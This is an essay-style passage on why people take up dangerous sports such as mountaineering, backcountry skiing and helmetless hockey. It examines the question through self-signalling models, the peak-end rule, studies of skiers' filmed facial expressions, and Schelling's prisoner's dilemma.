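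Perhaps climbers forget how bad it was. Loewenstein describes an "empathy gap": people who are warm and well fed can hardly imagine how they will feel or behave when they are cold and hungry. Some climbers also noticed that their memory of an expedition changed almost as soon as they reached the summit. A climber at home might therefore sign up for another trip because she wrongly expects to enjoy it. But these climbers knew that their memories were unreliable, and they kept climbing. (Books written afterwards are also a poor record of feelings, which researchers have since measured during sport.)

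Companionship does not explain much either. The older books praise it, but the recent ones describe loneliness and friends who became enemies. Loewenstein thinks modern climbers are simply more honest. He believes prestige matters more than climbers admit, but most climbs make nobody famous.

He proposes four other motives. Climbers want to learn something good about themselves, which economists call self-signalling, and to finish what they set out to do. They also enjoy mastering a difficult environment and find meaning in coming close to death. If he is right, people do not always choose what feels best, although their choices may still be consistent.

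### Climbing to learn about oneself

A person who wants to be brave can't find out by thinking whether she is brave. Climbing a mountain is a good way to find out because, as Cole puts it, climbers can hardly "fake it".

*Self-signaling and self-control* (Prelec and Bodner, 2003) describes an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky that shows how strong this motive can be. Subjects held a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The experimenters then told them about an inborn heart condition that shortens life and changes how well people tolerate cold after exercise. Half heard that the condition increased tolerance, and half that it reduced it. The subjects repeated the test after a minute on a treadmill, and the vast majority changed their times in the direction associated with a healthy heart. Doing so could not affect their hearts, and most of them did not realise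 what they were doing.

In Prelec and Bodner's model, an act has a direct value plus the value of what the person learns about herself from having done it:

$$\text{total utility} = u(x,\theta) + \lambda\left[\sum_{\theta} V(\theta)f(\theta \mid x) - \sum_{\theta} V(\theta)f(\theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is a trait she is unsure of, such as courage, and $u(x,\theta)$ is the direct value of act $x$ to someone with that trait. $V(\theta)$ is how good it would be to find out that she has it, and $\lambda$ is how much she cares about what she finds out. Her beliefs about the trait are $f(\theta)$ before she acts and $f(\theta \mid x)$ afterwards. The trait influences her actions even though she can't detect it by introspection.

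Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to be brave or timid. Let $\lambda$ be 1, and suppose that, on the scale where the rest of her life is worth 100, knowing she is brave is worth 2 more to her than knowing she is timid. She is considering a climb with a 0.003 chance of death. If only brave people choose such climbs, going would raise her belief that she is brave from 50 to 100 per cent, a gain of 1. Staying at home would lower it to zero, a loss of 1.

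| Choice | Cold and exhaustion | Fear | Risk of death | What she learns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave, climbs | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Brave, stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Timid, climbs | −0.4 | −1.7 | −0.3 | +1 | −1.4 |
| Timid, stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A person climbs if she is brave, even though every direct effect of the climb is bad, and stays at home if she is timid. Only brave people climb, so a climber who concludes that she is brave is right.

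Suppose somebody fits a handrail that makes it impossible to fall, and the fear disappears with the danger. The cold and exhaustion would still count 0.4 against the climb, but they are equally hard on brave and timid people, so enduring them would teach her nothing about her courage. She would therefore stay at home. In the inequality $B > pL$, a safer climb is always more attractive if $B$ stays the same, but here $B$ disappears along with $p$. (If she wanted to know about her endurance instead, the cold would still test it and the handrail would not matter.) The French climber Patrick Berhault seems to have felt something similar. Woodman, Hardy and Barlow (2015), in *Extreme athletes gain control through fear*, report that he said he didn't think he would climb without the notion of risk.

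Signalling of this kind gains people nothing on average. If half of them are brave, half gain 1 and half lose 1, and each climber also loses 0.8 to cold, fear and danger, so on average they would be better off without the mountain. Prelec and Bodner reach the same conclusion about self-image for anyone who interprets her own actions correctly. People who forget that they acted partly to impress themselves do better, because they end up with too high an opinion of themselves. Woodman, MacGregor and Hardy (2019), in *Risk can be good for self-esteem*, note that people who do high-risk sports tend to have higher self-esteem. That fits both cases, because the climbers in the table also think better of themselves than the people at home.

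The model explains veterans less well. Someone on her twentieth expedition should have little left to learn about her courage. Prelec and Bodner agree that a lifetime of evidence ought to outweigh any single act, but they think people give too much weight to their latest performance. A veteran might also choose harder routes, where the result is still in doubt. The model also works only if climbers remember their actions better than their feelings, because a woman who clearly remembers her terror already knows how brave she is. The climbers whose memories changed at the summit fit this assumption quite well.

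### Past the turnaround time

Guides on high mountains set a turnaround time, when everyone must start down even if they haven't reached the summit, so that they get back before dark or bad weather. Batista (2022), in *Why Some Entrepreneurs Don't Know When to Quit*, quotes the rule that guides agreed on Everest in 1996, that anyone not "within spitting distance" of the summit by 2 pm had to turn around. In that year's disaster, in which eight climbers died, the leaders of two expeditions, Rob Hall and Scott Fischer, both broke their turnaround times.

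Loewenstein explains such behaviour by goal completion. According to Cole, he thinks people have an almost obsessive desire to meet goals they set themselves, and use goals to overcome their preference for immediate comfort. A climber needs this desire to leave a warm sleeping bag at midnight, but near the summit it may stop her from turning back.

However, the turnaround time was part of her plan too. If people hate to depart from their plans, they should find it hard to stay out past 2 pm. This aversion can explain what happened on Everest only if the summit was the goal that mattered and the turnaround time was just a condition on pursuing it. This is plausible for ambitious climbers. In *Motivational orientation and risk taking in elite winter climbers*, achieving a goal was the climbers' primary motive.

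Climbers who went on after agreeing to turn back may have changed their preferences, or they may always have preferred the summit. Suppose a climber in camp believes that going on after 2 pm would add a 2 per cent chance of death, which on the usual scale lowers her expected utility by 2. She says the summit is worth only 1 to her, so she agrees to turn back at 2 pm, but when the time comes she goes on.

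She may have seen a clear sky and decided that the danger is only 0.5 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.5, so going on is consistent with everything she said in camp, even if a storm proves her wrong. Or the summit may have been worth 3 to her all along, and she agreed to the rule because her guide insisted. But if she still believes that the danger is 2 per cent and was sincere in camp, her preference has changed. The effort she has already made can't explain the change, because the rule was meant for a climber who had already done most of the work.

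Prelec and Bodner's model could explain why a climber might promise to turn back at 2 pm and then break the promise. By promising, she shows herself that she is prudent, and she enjoys that immediately. Suppose that enjoyment is worth 0.3, and that turning back would leave her worse off by 1, after allowing for the danger. Suppose also that she has only a 20 per cent chance of being late. In camp, the promise carries an expected loss of 0.2, which is less than 0.3, so she makes it. If she is late, keeping the promise at 2 pm would leave her worse off by 1, so she breaks it. In this case she wanted the summit all along, even when she made the promise.

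Her record also matters. In the model, a lapse is worst for someone who almost never lapses, because it is more surprising. If a climber who has never turned back thinks of retreat as weakness, her first retreat will be very bad news about herself, whereas a climber who prides herself on her judgement might see it as good news.

McMullen and Kier (2016) offer a different explanation. They distinguish a deliberative mindset, in which people choose a goal, from an implemental mindset, in which they pursue it. A climber in the implemental mindset may not weigh the summit against the danger at 2 pm, because she is thinking about how to get up the next slope. She would then continue without having made a new choice, so we could not infer her preferences from her continuing.

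Lack of oxygen may also have affected people's judgement on Everest, but it is less likely to explain what Loewenstein did in 1986 on Mount Assiniboine, a Canadian peak less than half as high. In APS Observer's *Mountainous Memoirs*, he recalls that bad weather had prevented one climb after another and the holiday was nearly over. The other climbers in the hut looked at the weather and went down. He insisted on going up, and says that he "almost killed" his wife. The earlier failures had left him with one last chance to complete a decent climb, though they had not made the mountain any safer.

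Guides distrust the judgements people make near a summit. The mountaineering magazine bergundsteigen advises them to treat turnaround times as binding commitments to themselves. In Alliance for Decision Education's *Everest and Extreme Decision-Making*, the expedition doctor Ken Kamler defends turnaround times as protection against flawed decisions made in the moment, and says the true goal on Everest is not to get to the top. This advice makes sense if climbers who go on past their turnaround time are making a mistake by their own standards. If they just wanted the summit more than they had admitted, the advice would only stop them from getting what they want.

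### Mastery, meaning and control

People enjoy doing things they are good at, and Loewenstein thinks this is especially true of mastering a hostile environment. A feeling of control also reduces fear and makes pain easier to bear. He suggests this is why mountaineers can be calm about dangers they can influence but afraid of falling rocks.

In expected utility theory, a death from rockfall is no worse than a death from a climber's own slip. But a danger she can manage may bring a benefit that rockfall does not, so she could accept 400 micromorts from a difficult climb and refuse 100 from loose rock without being inconsistent. In *A Qualitative Approach on Motives and Aspects of Risks in Freeriding*, a professional skier said he takes more risks jumping off cliffs than with avalanches, and will not jump where a fall could hurt him really badly. Ten of the 40 people interviewed made a similar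 distinction.

They may also underestimate the dangers they feel they control. Most of those interviewed said they took risks only when they could influence the outcome, and these people thought driving was more dangerous than freeriding. We can't check this directly, because nobody knows how many people freeride. Ebert and Robertson quote Will Gadd, a leading ice climber who had lost 27 friends in the mountains. He dismisses a similar claim about driving to the mountains as self-delusion.

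Loewenstein uses "meaning" to refer to how climbers changed after nearly dying. Almost all wanted to spend more time on their personal relationships and less on work and possessions. That is a real benefit but an odd reason to go climbing again, since a person who has learned that her family matters most has a good reason to stay at home.

A recent study links meaning to mastery. In the University of Mississippi's *Why Some Adventurers Chase Danger to Find Meaning* (2025), the marketing professor Christopher Newman describes joining 21 other people on a five-day guided climb of Mount Rainier, in Washington state. About one in four never reached the summit. Some months later he and his colleagues interviewed eight of the climbers and found that people took pride in managing the danger through preparation and skill, and cared less about the thrill. Kopp, one of Newman's co-authors, writes in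 the summary *Why Do Consumers Risk Their Lives to Climb Mountains?* (2025) that the climbers' deepest satisfaction did not come primarily from the summit.

If so, a climber who turns back at 2 pm has already had most of what she came for, which is hard to reconcile with goal completion. Clients on a guided climb may want different things from elite climbers, but eight interviews are too few to tell.

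Newman and his colleagues interpret their findings with terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death cling more firmly to their culture's values. On this view, climbers prepare carefully because other climbers do, and feeling like real climbers makes them less anxious about the danger. But staying at home would also remove that anxiety, so the theory explains how people behave on a mountain better than why they go. *Registered Replication Report* (2025), a project involving 22 laboratories in 11 countries, also notes considerable ambiguity about the size of the effects the theory predicts.

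Other psychologists have tried to measure motives with questionnaires. For a long time they relied on a sensation-seeking scale. *What factors explain extreme sport participation?*, a systematic review, cites studies in which extreme athletes scored higher on it. Willegers, Woodman and Tilley (2022) object that the scale measures whether people are inclined to do exciting things, not why they do them. One of its items asks whether the person often wishes to be a mountain climber, so mountain climbers can be expected to score highly.

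Barlow, Woodman and Hardy (2013), in *Great expectations*, therefore developed a questionnaire with separate scores for sensation seeking, emotion regulation and agency (the feeling of being in charge of one's own life). Sensation seeking was strongly associated with skydiving, while emotion regulation and agency were associated with mountaineering. This supports Loewenstein, because it suggests mountaineers want something other than excitement.

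Woodman and colleagues explain the result by what climbers lack in everyday life. They say some people who do high-risk sports feel they have little control there, particularly in a relationship with a loving partner, and find it hard to identify or express their emotions. Fear is easy to identify, and overcoming it feels like an achievement. In three studies, they found that people who had more difficulty expressing emotions were also more likely to have accidents.

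But in *Risk is good for you*, climbers reported less difficulty with agency and emotions in everyday life than people in low-risk sports or a control group. The researchers think climbing gives people an experience of control that then helps them elsewhere. That would reconcile the two findings, but it is also possible that people who cope well are more likely to keep climbing. Researchers would need to follow people from before their first climb to find out.

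The freeriders gave simpler reasons. Challenge was the most common, mentioned by 36 of the 40, followed by nature and friends. Thirty-nine said they tried to minimise the risk, but all 40 were current or former sponsored athletes, who might prefer not to sound reckless.

### Is the risk part of the value?

Ebert and Robertson, both philosophers and climbers, argue that mountaineering can be worth doing partly because it is risky. They are replying to Kevin Krein, who thinks it is worth doing despite the risk, for other goods such as nature, challenge and exhilaration. Krein points out that people can get exhilaration more easily, for example by driving fast.

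Ebert and Robertson answer that this is a different kind of exhilaration. After frostbite on the first ascent of Annapurna ended Louis Lachenal's serious climbing, he took to driving dangerously but found it a poor substitute. They argue that having overcome the dangers of a serious climb is part of its satisfaction, not just a means to it, so the same climb without the danger would have been a different experience.

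They defend a risk only if the climber has good grounds for believing that she has the skill to overcome the danger, and then does so by skill rather than luck. They may underestimate how hard it is to have such grounds, since a climber's safe record proves as little as a BASE jumper's.

They also find it hard to see how something that gives mountaineering its value could make it unjustified. But danger can add to the value of a climb and add even more to its cost. Suppose a chance of death $p$ adds $2\sqrt{p}$ to the value of a climb, so that each extra bit of danger adds less than the one before. With $L = 100$, the net effect of the danger is

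$$2\sqrt{p} - 100p$$

The net gain from danger is greatest at 100 micromorts, where danger adds 0.02 and subtracts 0.01. At 400 micromorts it adds 0.04 and subtracts 0.04. On Denali, at 3,200 micromorts, it adds about 0.11 and subtracts 0.32, so the climb's other benefits would have to make up the difference. Denali may therefore be a bad choice for this climber, even though she values danger for exactly the reason Ebert and Robertson give.

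The same reasoning explains how freeriders can value danger and still try to minimise it. One said that she always makes the risk as small as possible, but that the little chance that remains is part of it, and that a prepared run would not be exciting. She chooses a slope she can't make completely safe, then skis it as safely as she can.

### A longer list of goods

Expected utility theory can accommodate most of this, since we can add summits, skill and meaning to a utility function that already contains warmth and food. Loewenstein's evidence would then count only against economists who left such things out.

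We risk adding to the list whenever someone does something it doesn't explain. Climbers sometimes do this themselves. Cole reports that expeditions adopt scientific or humanitarian goals to hide a wish for fame, and emphasise those goals if they fail to reach the summit. Hart (2019), in *Exploring Cognitive Dissonance on a Ski Mountaineering Traverse*, describes her discomfort while climbing a 5,530-metre peak in Peru. She tried distracting herself, playing the problem down and justifying what she was doing, and finally changed her attitude. If asked at the end why she had gone, she might have given a reason that she did not have at the start.

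Loewenstein's motives are still better than an unexplained large $B$, because we can test each one separately. A climber who wants to know whether she is brave should lose interest if the climb becomes safe. If she wants to complete a goal, stopping 50 metres below the summit should disappoint her about as much as stopping 500 metres below it. If she wants mastery, she should mind a risk of rockfall more than an equal risk of slipping.

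If we can appeal to any of these motives, we can explain whatever a climber does. We can say that she values mastery if she turns back at 2 pm and the summit if she goes on. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure each climber's motives before an expedition and use them to predict who will turn back. Barlow and colleagues' questionnaire measures motives separately from choices, but they used it to compare two sports, not to predict decisions on a mountain.

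Self-signalling also needs more than a longer list, because what a person learns from an act depends on what else she could have done. Suppose a climber can only take an ordinary route or stay at home. Taking the route proves her courage. If a much harder route is also open, taking the ordinary one shows that she avoided it, and she may no longer think the climb is worth the cold. Her ranking of the ordinary route and home would then have changed because of an option she did not take. We can save the theory by redescribing the outcome as "I climbed the ordinary route when I could have tried the hard one", if we have separate evidence that she cares about the difference. The cold-water experiment shows that people can care about such things, but it does not show that mountaineers do.

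Some climbers weigh whatever they get from climbing against the danger. Loewenstein told APS Observer that he was an avid climber until he had children and "couldn't tolerate the risk". Like Chanel's colleagues who became parents, he may have felt he had more to lose, though having children may also have made climbing less appealing.

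## Backcountry skiers filmed on the way down

Loewenstein had to rely on what mountaineers wrote afterwards. To find out whether people enjoy a dangerous sport while doing it, researchers have to measure the feeling at the time. A group of Norwegian psychologists tried this by filming the faces of backcountry skiers, who climb a mountain away from any ski resort and ski down it. Their study builds on earlier work, done mostly in laboratories and hospitals, on how separate moments add up to a good or bad experience.

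### Adding up the moments

Kahneman and colleagues start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a person feels at one moment. Zero on the scale is a moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, much as water can feel neither hot nor cold. If $u(t)$ is the feeling at time $t$, the experienced utility of an episode that lasts for a time $T$ is

$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

An hour at 2 is therefore worth as much as two hours at 1. The economist Francis Edgeworth described the same idea in 1881. He imagined a machine that would continually record a person's pleasure as a curve, and the area under the curve would be the quantity of happiness.

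The formula follows from a few axioms. A neutral period adds nothing to an episode, feeling better at any moment can't make the episode worse, and replacing one part with a better part improves the whole. These axioms lead to a sum over time, but the ratings must first be rescaled, because a pain rated 8 may not be twice as bad as a pain rated 4. If equal steps on the scale stand for equal differences in feeling, the ratings can be added as they are. For example, if each injection in a course of painful daily injections hurts equally, nine are worse than seven by the pain of two (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993).

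In this formula the order of the moments makes no difference beyond its effect on each rating. A cup of tea is much nicer after a cold climb than before it, and the rating the climber gives while she drinks it already includes that extra pleasure.

### Choosing the longer pain

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people choose the episode with less total pain. Thirty-two male students each held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students did the short trial first. After both trials, the experimenter told them that they would have to repeat one and asked which they would choose.

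Twenty-two of the 32, or 69 per cent, chose the longer trial. The students had been rating their pain throughout, which might have drawn their attention to the improvement at the end, so the researchers repeated the experiment without the ratings. This time 24 of 37 chose the longer trial.

The researchers favour the peak–end rule as an explanation. Under this rule, people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last. On a scale from 0 to 14, the average pain was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and in the longer trial it then fell to about 5.7. If we take 8.4 as the peak, the rule gives the short trial a score of 8.4 and the long trial about 7, although the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and half a minute more. For 11 students the pain barely fell at the end of the long trial, so the rule predicts little preference for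 either trial. Six of them preferred the short trial and five preferred the long one.

On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, though six got it the wrong way round. So most of those who chose the longer trial can't have done so because they misjudged its length. After comparing the two, one student muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake, and doubt that anyone would have kept his hand in the water after 60 seconds if the experimenter had offered a dry towel.

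Ignoring the length of an episode in this way is called duration neglect. Kahneman and colleagues report it in patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that was often painful. The patients rated their discomfort every minute and judged the whole procedure afterwards. Their later judgements correlated at 0.67 with the average of their discomfort at its peak and at the end, but at only 0.03 with the length of the procedure. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute at the end for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before, and these patients as a group remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the other half did.

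Later research has supported the rule. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled earlier studies in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found a large peak–end effect, stronger than the effect of an episode's duration, beginning or mildest moment.

If the rule also applied to expeditions, a mountaineer who was cold and frightened for three weeks, then had ten wonderful minutes on the summit and a good dinner in the valley at the end, would remember the trip fondly. She would remember it just as fondly if the cold part had lasted six weeks. This would explain why people go back to mountains they did not enjoy. But the experiments Kahneman and colleagues describe used short episodes in which people sat or lay still, and no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. Skiing down a mountain is a better test because the skier is active and her feelings are likely to change on the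 way.

### What the cameras recorded

For *Skiing and Thinking About It* (2018), Hetland, Vittersø and colleagues recruited 53 backcountry skiers, nearly all Norwegian. Each skier chose a mountain and a route and climbed up with at least one researcher. At the top, the skier put on a helmet with two cameras, one filming the view and the other filming the skier's face. The descent took 32 minutes on average, including breaks. In the car park at the bottom, the skiers filled in a questionnaire about how they had felt.

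Software scored the face in every frame, 25 times a second, from 0 to 1 for happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear, surprise and a neutral state. Kahneman and colleagues had listed facial expressions among the possible measures of instant utility. There was some reason to trust outward signs, because an observer's minute-by-minute estimates of discomfort in 53 colonoscopy patients predicted quite well how the patients later judged the procedure.

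Hetland and colleagues compared skiing with breaks, which they defined as stops of at least ten seconds or stretches so slow that the skier had to push with her poles. They had enough film of both for 33 people. The average happiness score was about 0.14 during skiing and roughly twice that during breaks.

The skiers' facial expressions on the way down poorly predicted the emotions they wrote down at the bottom. Among the 46 skiers with enough film for this comparison, those who had looked happier did not report more happiness. The researchers tested all 35 pairings of seven facial scores with five reported emotions and found four statistically significant relationships, where about two would be expected by chance. One of the four made obvious sense, since people who had looked sadder reported less happiness.

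Finally, they divided each descent into seven equal parts to see whether the beginning or the end especially influenced the later report. Only 27 skiers had enough film in every part. No expression in any part predicted how the skiers felt about the run as a whole.

### How much can a face show?

On average, 44.5 per cent of the film was unusable. The software failed when the sun was behind the skier, when a scarf covered part of her face, or when a fall had knocked the camera out of position. Skiers are probably less happy when they fall, so the missing film may differ from the usable film.

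The small samples matter most for the claim that faces and reports were unrelated. The estimated relationship between expressed and reported happiness was −0.05 with a standard error of 0.25, so the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.55 to 0.45. A value near the top of that range would mean that people who look happier feel happier afterwards. When the researchers separated skiing from breaks, they had 31 people and 14 facial scores, which left almost no chance of finding anything. Hetland and colleagues call the results tentative and exploratory.

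The result on beginnings and endings is weak evidence against the peak–end rule for the same reason. The researchers also did not test the peaks. A skier's memory might depend on the best turn of the day, which could come anywhere on the mountain. If the skiers' faces measured feeling as well as the patients' own ratings did, an effect as strong as the one in the hospital would probably be visible even with 27 people. So either the rule works less well for skiing, or the faces were a worse measure.

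There are good reasons to doubt the software's readings of the skiers' faces. It recognised happiness in 96 per cent of the relevant images in two standard sets of pictures, but the people in those pictures were not skiing. Happiness is the only positive emotion it can recognise. It has no category for interest, and an interested face looks a lot like a sad one, with the brows lowered and their inner ends raised. Sadness was the most common emotion on the skiers' faces after happiness, whereas skydivers and BASE jumpers in an earlier study had reported no sadness. Hetland and colleagues suspect that some of the "sadness" was interest. The skiers also had to take off their goggles for the camera, so they may have screwed up their eyes in the wind.

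The smiles are hard to interpret too. People smile more when they talk to somebody, and skiers are more likely to talk when they stop. A skier who grins at her friends during a break may not feel better than she did two minutes earlier, when nobody could see her.

The skiers' own reports suggest they enjoyed the skiing. On a questionnaire, they rated how much pleasure they had felt at seven moments, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 7.2 just before they set off, between 6.1 and 6.9 on the way down, and 7.1 just after they stopped. By this measure, skiing was almost as pleasant as standing still, rather than half as pleasant. The skiers gave these ratings from memory, but only minutes later.

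The cameras also ran only on the way down. The skiers typically climbed 600 to 800 metres first, which probably took much longer than the descent, and nobody measured how they felt on the climb. So we can't determine the experienced utility of the whole outing from the film.

### Absorbed while skiing, happy afterwards

Hetland and colleagues explain the difference between skiing and breaks with a theory that Vittersø developed. According to this theory, a person doing something difficult alternates between acting and checking how it is going. While she acts, her feelings depend on the difficulty. An easy task bores her, a slightly harder one pleases her, and an even harder one absorbs her. If the task is too hard, she becomes frustrated or afraid. When she checks, her feelings depend on her goals. A skier feels happy when she stops, looks back up the slope and sees that she has skied it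 well.

The better-known theory of flow offers a different explanation. Flow is complete absorption in a task that matches one's skill, and the theory holds that people in flow enjoy themselves but are too busy to notice until later. The film can't be used to distinguish between the two theories, because the software can't detect absorption. The questionnaires give Vittersø's theory a little support. The skiers' interest tended to rise with their fear, but their pleasure did not, which suggests that interest and pleasure are different feelings.

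The sum of moments depends heavily on how we score absorption. Suppose a skier spends 25 minutes skiing and five minutes on breaks, which are worth 4 a minute. By comparison, half an hour on a sofa is mildly pleasant and worth 1 a minute.

| Half an hour | If absorption is worth 0 | If absorption is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skiing, with breaks | 20 | 95 |
| On the sofa | 30 | 30 |

The sofa is better if absorption is neutral, but the mountain is much better if absorption is a good feeling of another kind. A more accurate camera would not settle this, because we would still have to decide whether being absorbed is good in itself. *Back to Kahneman* argues more generally that a measure of experienced utility has to capture every relevant aspect of a moment, and that this may be hard.

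### Choosing something other than happiness

So far we have assumed that people who go skiing are at least trying to feel good. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked 2,699 people about imaginary choices, such as whether to take a job that pays more or one that allows more sleep. Most said which option they would choose and which would make them happier. The others answered only one of these questions, as a check on the method.

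The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average. The table shows the disagreements for some of the choices that the researchers gave students at Cornell University. It leaves out students who expected no difference in happiness.

| Choice | Disagreed | Most common disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 5% | No clear pattern |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 17% | Family happier, money chosen (12%) |
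| More sleep or more pay | 24% | Sleep happier, pay chosen (23%) |
| A sociable college or a selective one | 25% | Sociable happier, selective chosen (22%) |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 38% | Interest happier, career chosen (35%) |

The choice of fruit was a check on the method. Hardly anyone has a reason to choose an orange except to enjoy it, so the 5 per cent gives a rough idea of how often people answer carelessly. Careless answers should also go in both directions about equally. In the other choices, nearly all the disagreements went one way, so many students must have been willing to give up some happiness for something else.

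Benjamin and colleagues found that, after allowing for expected happiness, choices depended most on a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status. Purpose and control resemble two of Loewenstein's four motives, meaning and mastery. Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor of choices.

The choices were all hypothetical, and none involved danger. The students also tended to give up happiness for money or a better career, which is not what mountaineers do. A climber who leaves a good job to live in a van is arguably choosing happiness more than the students did. But the study makes it less strange that a person would go on an expedition she expects to dislike. The most careful choosers also may not be the ones who put happiness first, since students most often chose against it on the questions that the researchers had designed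 to resemble important decisions in students' lives.

### Which measure should count?

Suppose a skier looks blank on the way down, remembers the day as wonderful, and would go again tomorrow. To judge whether the skiing was good for her, we have to choose between what she felt, what she remembers and what she wants.

The case for judging by experience is that she lives through every minute, including those she forgets. People care about length when they think about it. When Kahneman and a colleague showed people descriptions of a short and a long painful episode side by side, almost everyone chose the short one. The students in the cold-water experiment seem to have chosen the longer trial because they were comparing memories rather than amounts of pain. Judging by experience also correctly implies that the man with two toasters is worse off with the one that shocks him.

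However, it is hard to say where an experience ends. *Back to Kahneman* also requires each episode to be independent of the others, but a mountaineering trip affects many later evenings. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by treating a safari and the slide shows that follow it as a single outcome. Suppose each of the 336 waking hours in a three-week expedition is worth −1, and each hour spent looking back on it is worth 2. The climber would need 168 hours of reminiscing to break even, or a little over three years at an hour a week. So if she survives, a good memory can make a miserable trip worthwhile even if only experience counts.

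The argument for giving weight to memory is that the moments are soon over, while the memory may last for decades. Memory also guides what people do next. The doctors who prolonged the colonoscopy hoped that patients who remembered it more favourably would be more willing to have another. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should add pain for the sake of a better memory. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, replies that Kahneman's experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. If the better memory leads a patient to accept an examination that saves her life, her longer life, rather than the memory itself, easily justifies the extra minute.

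Memory is a particularly bad measure for dangerous sports because the people who had the worst days are dead and can't report their memories. The inequality $B > pL$ also requires us to measure the benefit of the outing and the loss from dying on the same scale. At a risk of one in 160,000, the figure Ebert and colleagues used for a ski tour, someone with forty good years ahead loses about 2.2 hours of expected life, and the skiing has to be worth more than that. This calculation makes sense if longer lives are better. If we judged whole lives by their peak and their end, a skier who had just had the best day of her life would lose almost nothing by dying on the way back to the car. Hardly anyone believes that, so we can't use remembered utility for $L$, and it would be inconsistent to use it only for $B$.

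The third possibility is to go by what the skier would want after carefully considering the facts. She can then care about things other than feelings, as Benjamin and colleagues' students did. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* reports that Kahneman later gave up on happiness, and raises the possibility that researchers who call such choices mistakes have misunderstood what people want. Even in their 1997 paper, Kahneman and colleagues thought freedom was a better argument against interfering with people's choices than the claim that people know what is good for them.

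It is hard to say which preference is the considered one. In the cold-water experiment, people who had only read about the two trials would presumably have refused the extra 30 seconds, while most of those who had felt both chose the longer trial. Kahneman and colleagues point out that we usually trust a choice more when it comes from personal experience, and they admit that there may be no simple answer. But the students who chose the longer trial were relying on a misleading memory of which trial had hurt more overall. If they saw their own ratings and changed their minds, it would be reasonable to treat the new choice as the considered one.

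Researchers could do the same for skiers. They could show a skier the film of her face, her ratings from each part of the mountain and the best estimate of the death rate, and then ask whether she wants to go again. If she had believed that she was happy all the way down, she might decide that half an hour of concentration is not worth the danger. If she says that she goes for the concentration, neither the film nor her memory gives anyone, including an economist or a machine that learns from her choices, a good reason to treat her choice as a mistake.

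## Hockey helmets and the athlete's bargain: risk under competition

A skier who isn't competing can decide how much danger to accept without considering an opponent, but in a contest the benefit of a risk often depends on whether rivals take it too. The economist Thomas Schelling used ice hockey as his leading example of this in a paper on either-or choices that affect other people.

### Why players went bare-headed

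After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick in 1969, Newsweek considered why so few players wore helmets. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) quotes the magazine's answers. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players thought a helmet would make them play worse, and others feared that opponents would laugh at them. One unnamed player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Don Awrey, another Boston player, announced that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anybody said, but Schelling remarks that local television viewers knew he did not.

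Suppose a helmet is worth 2 to a player in safety. Suppose also that a bare-headed player sees and hears a little better, which adds 3 to his result and takes 3 from a helmeted opponent's. If both players wear helmets, or neither does, this advantage cancels out. Each cell of the table lists the player's own result first and the opponent's second.

| | Opponent wears a helmet | Opponent goes bare-headed |
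|---|---|---|
| Player wears a helmet | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player goes bare-headed | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Against a helmeted opponent, a player gets 3 without a helmet and 2 with one. Against a bare-headed opponent, he gets 0 without a helmet and −1 with one. He therefore does better without a helmet whatever the opponent does. The opponent reasons the same way, so both go bare-headed and get 0, although a rule requiring helmets would give them 2 each.

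Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In Schelling's definition, each person has one choice that is best for him whatever the other does, that choice harms the other, and the harm outweighs the gain. Here, when a player takes off his helmet, he always gains 1 and his opponent always loses 3.

Schelling extends the idea to large groups. If a fraction $x$ of a player's opponents wear helmets, his average payoff is $3x - 1$ with a helmet and $3x$ without. Once more than a third of the league wears helmets, the wearers are better off than they would be if everyone went bare-headed. A large enough group could therefore gain from an agreement even if the other players refused to join. But each member could raise his own payoff by 1 by breaking the agreement, so somebody has to enforce it.

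### What a bare head reveals

The bare-headed player is maximising expected utility, because in the inequality $B > pL$ his benefit is 3 and his expected loss is 2. An economist who relies on revealed preference can correctly infer that he would rather play without a helmet, given what his opponents do. The economist would be wrong to infer that he is content with the danger of bare-headed hockey, because no single player chooses how dangerous hockey is. When everyone goes bare-headed, the players lose the benefit of 3 but still face the danger. The same mistake is possible wherever safety means giving up a competitive advantage, as it may among AI developers.

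We also can't infer much from his choice about how much he values safety. He would play without a helmet whether the protection were worth 2.9 or 0.1 to him. He would do the same if he disliked helmets so much that wearing one was worth −1 even when everyone else wore one, but he would then oppose the rule. Finding out which players want a rule therefore requires asking them.

People often overestimate how much evidence of this kind exists. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) claims that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. Schelling's 1973 paper mentions no ballot and relies on Newsweek's unnamed player, who thought that most others felt as he did. Gray writes in *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule* that helmets met with resistance. The table may describe many of the 1969 players or only a few.

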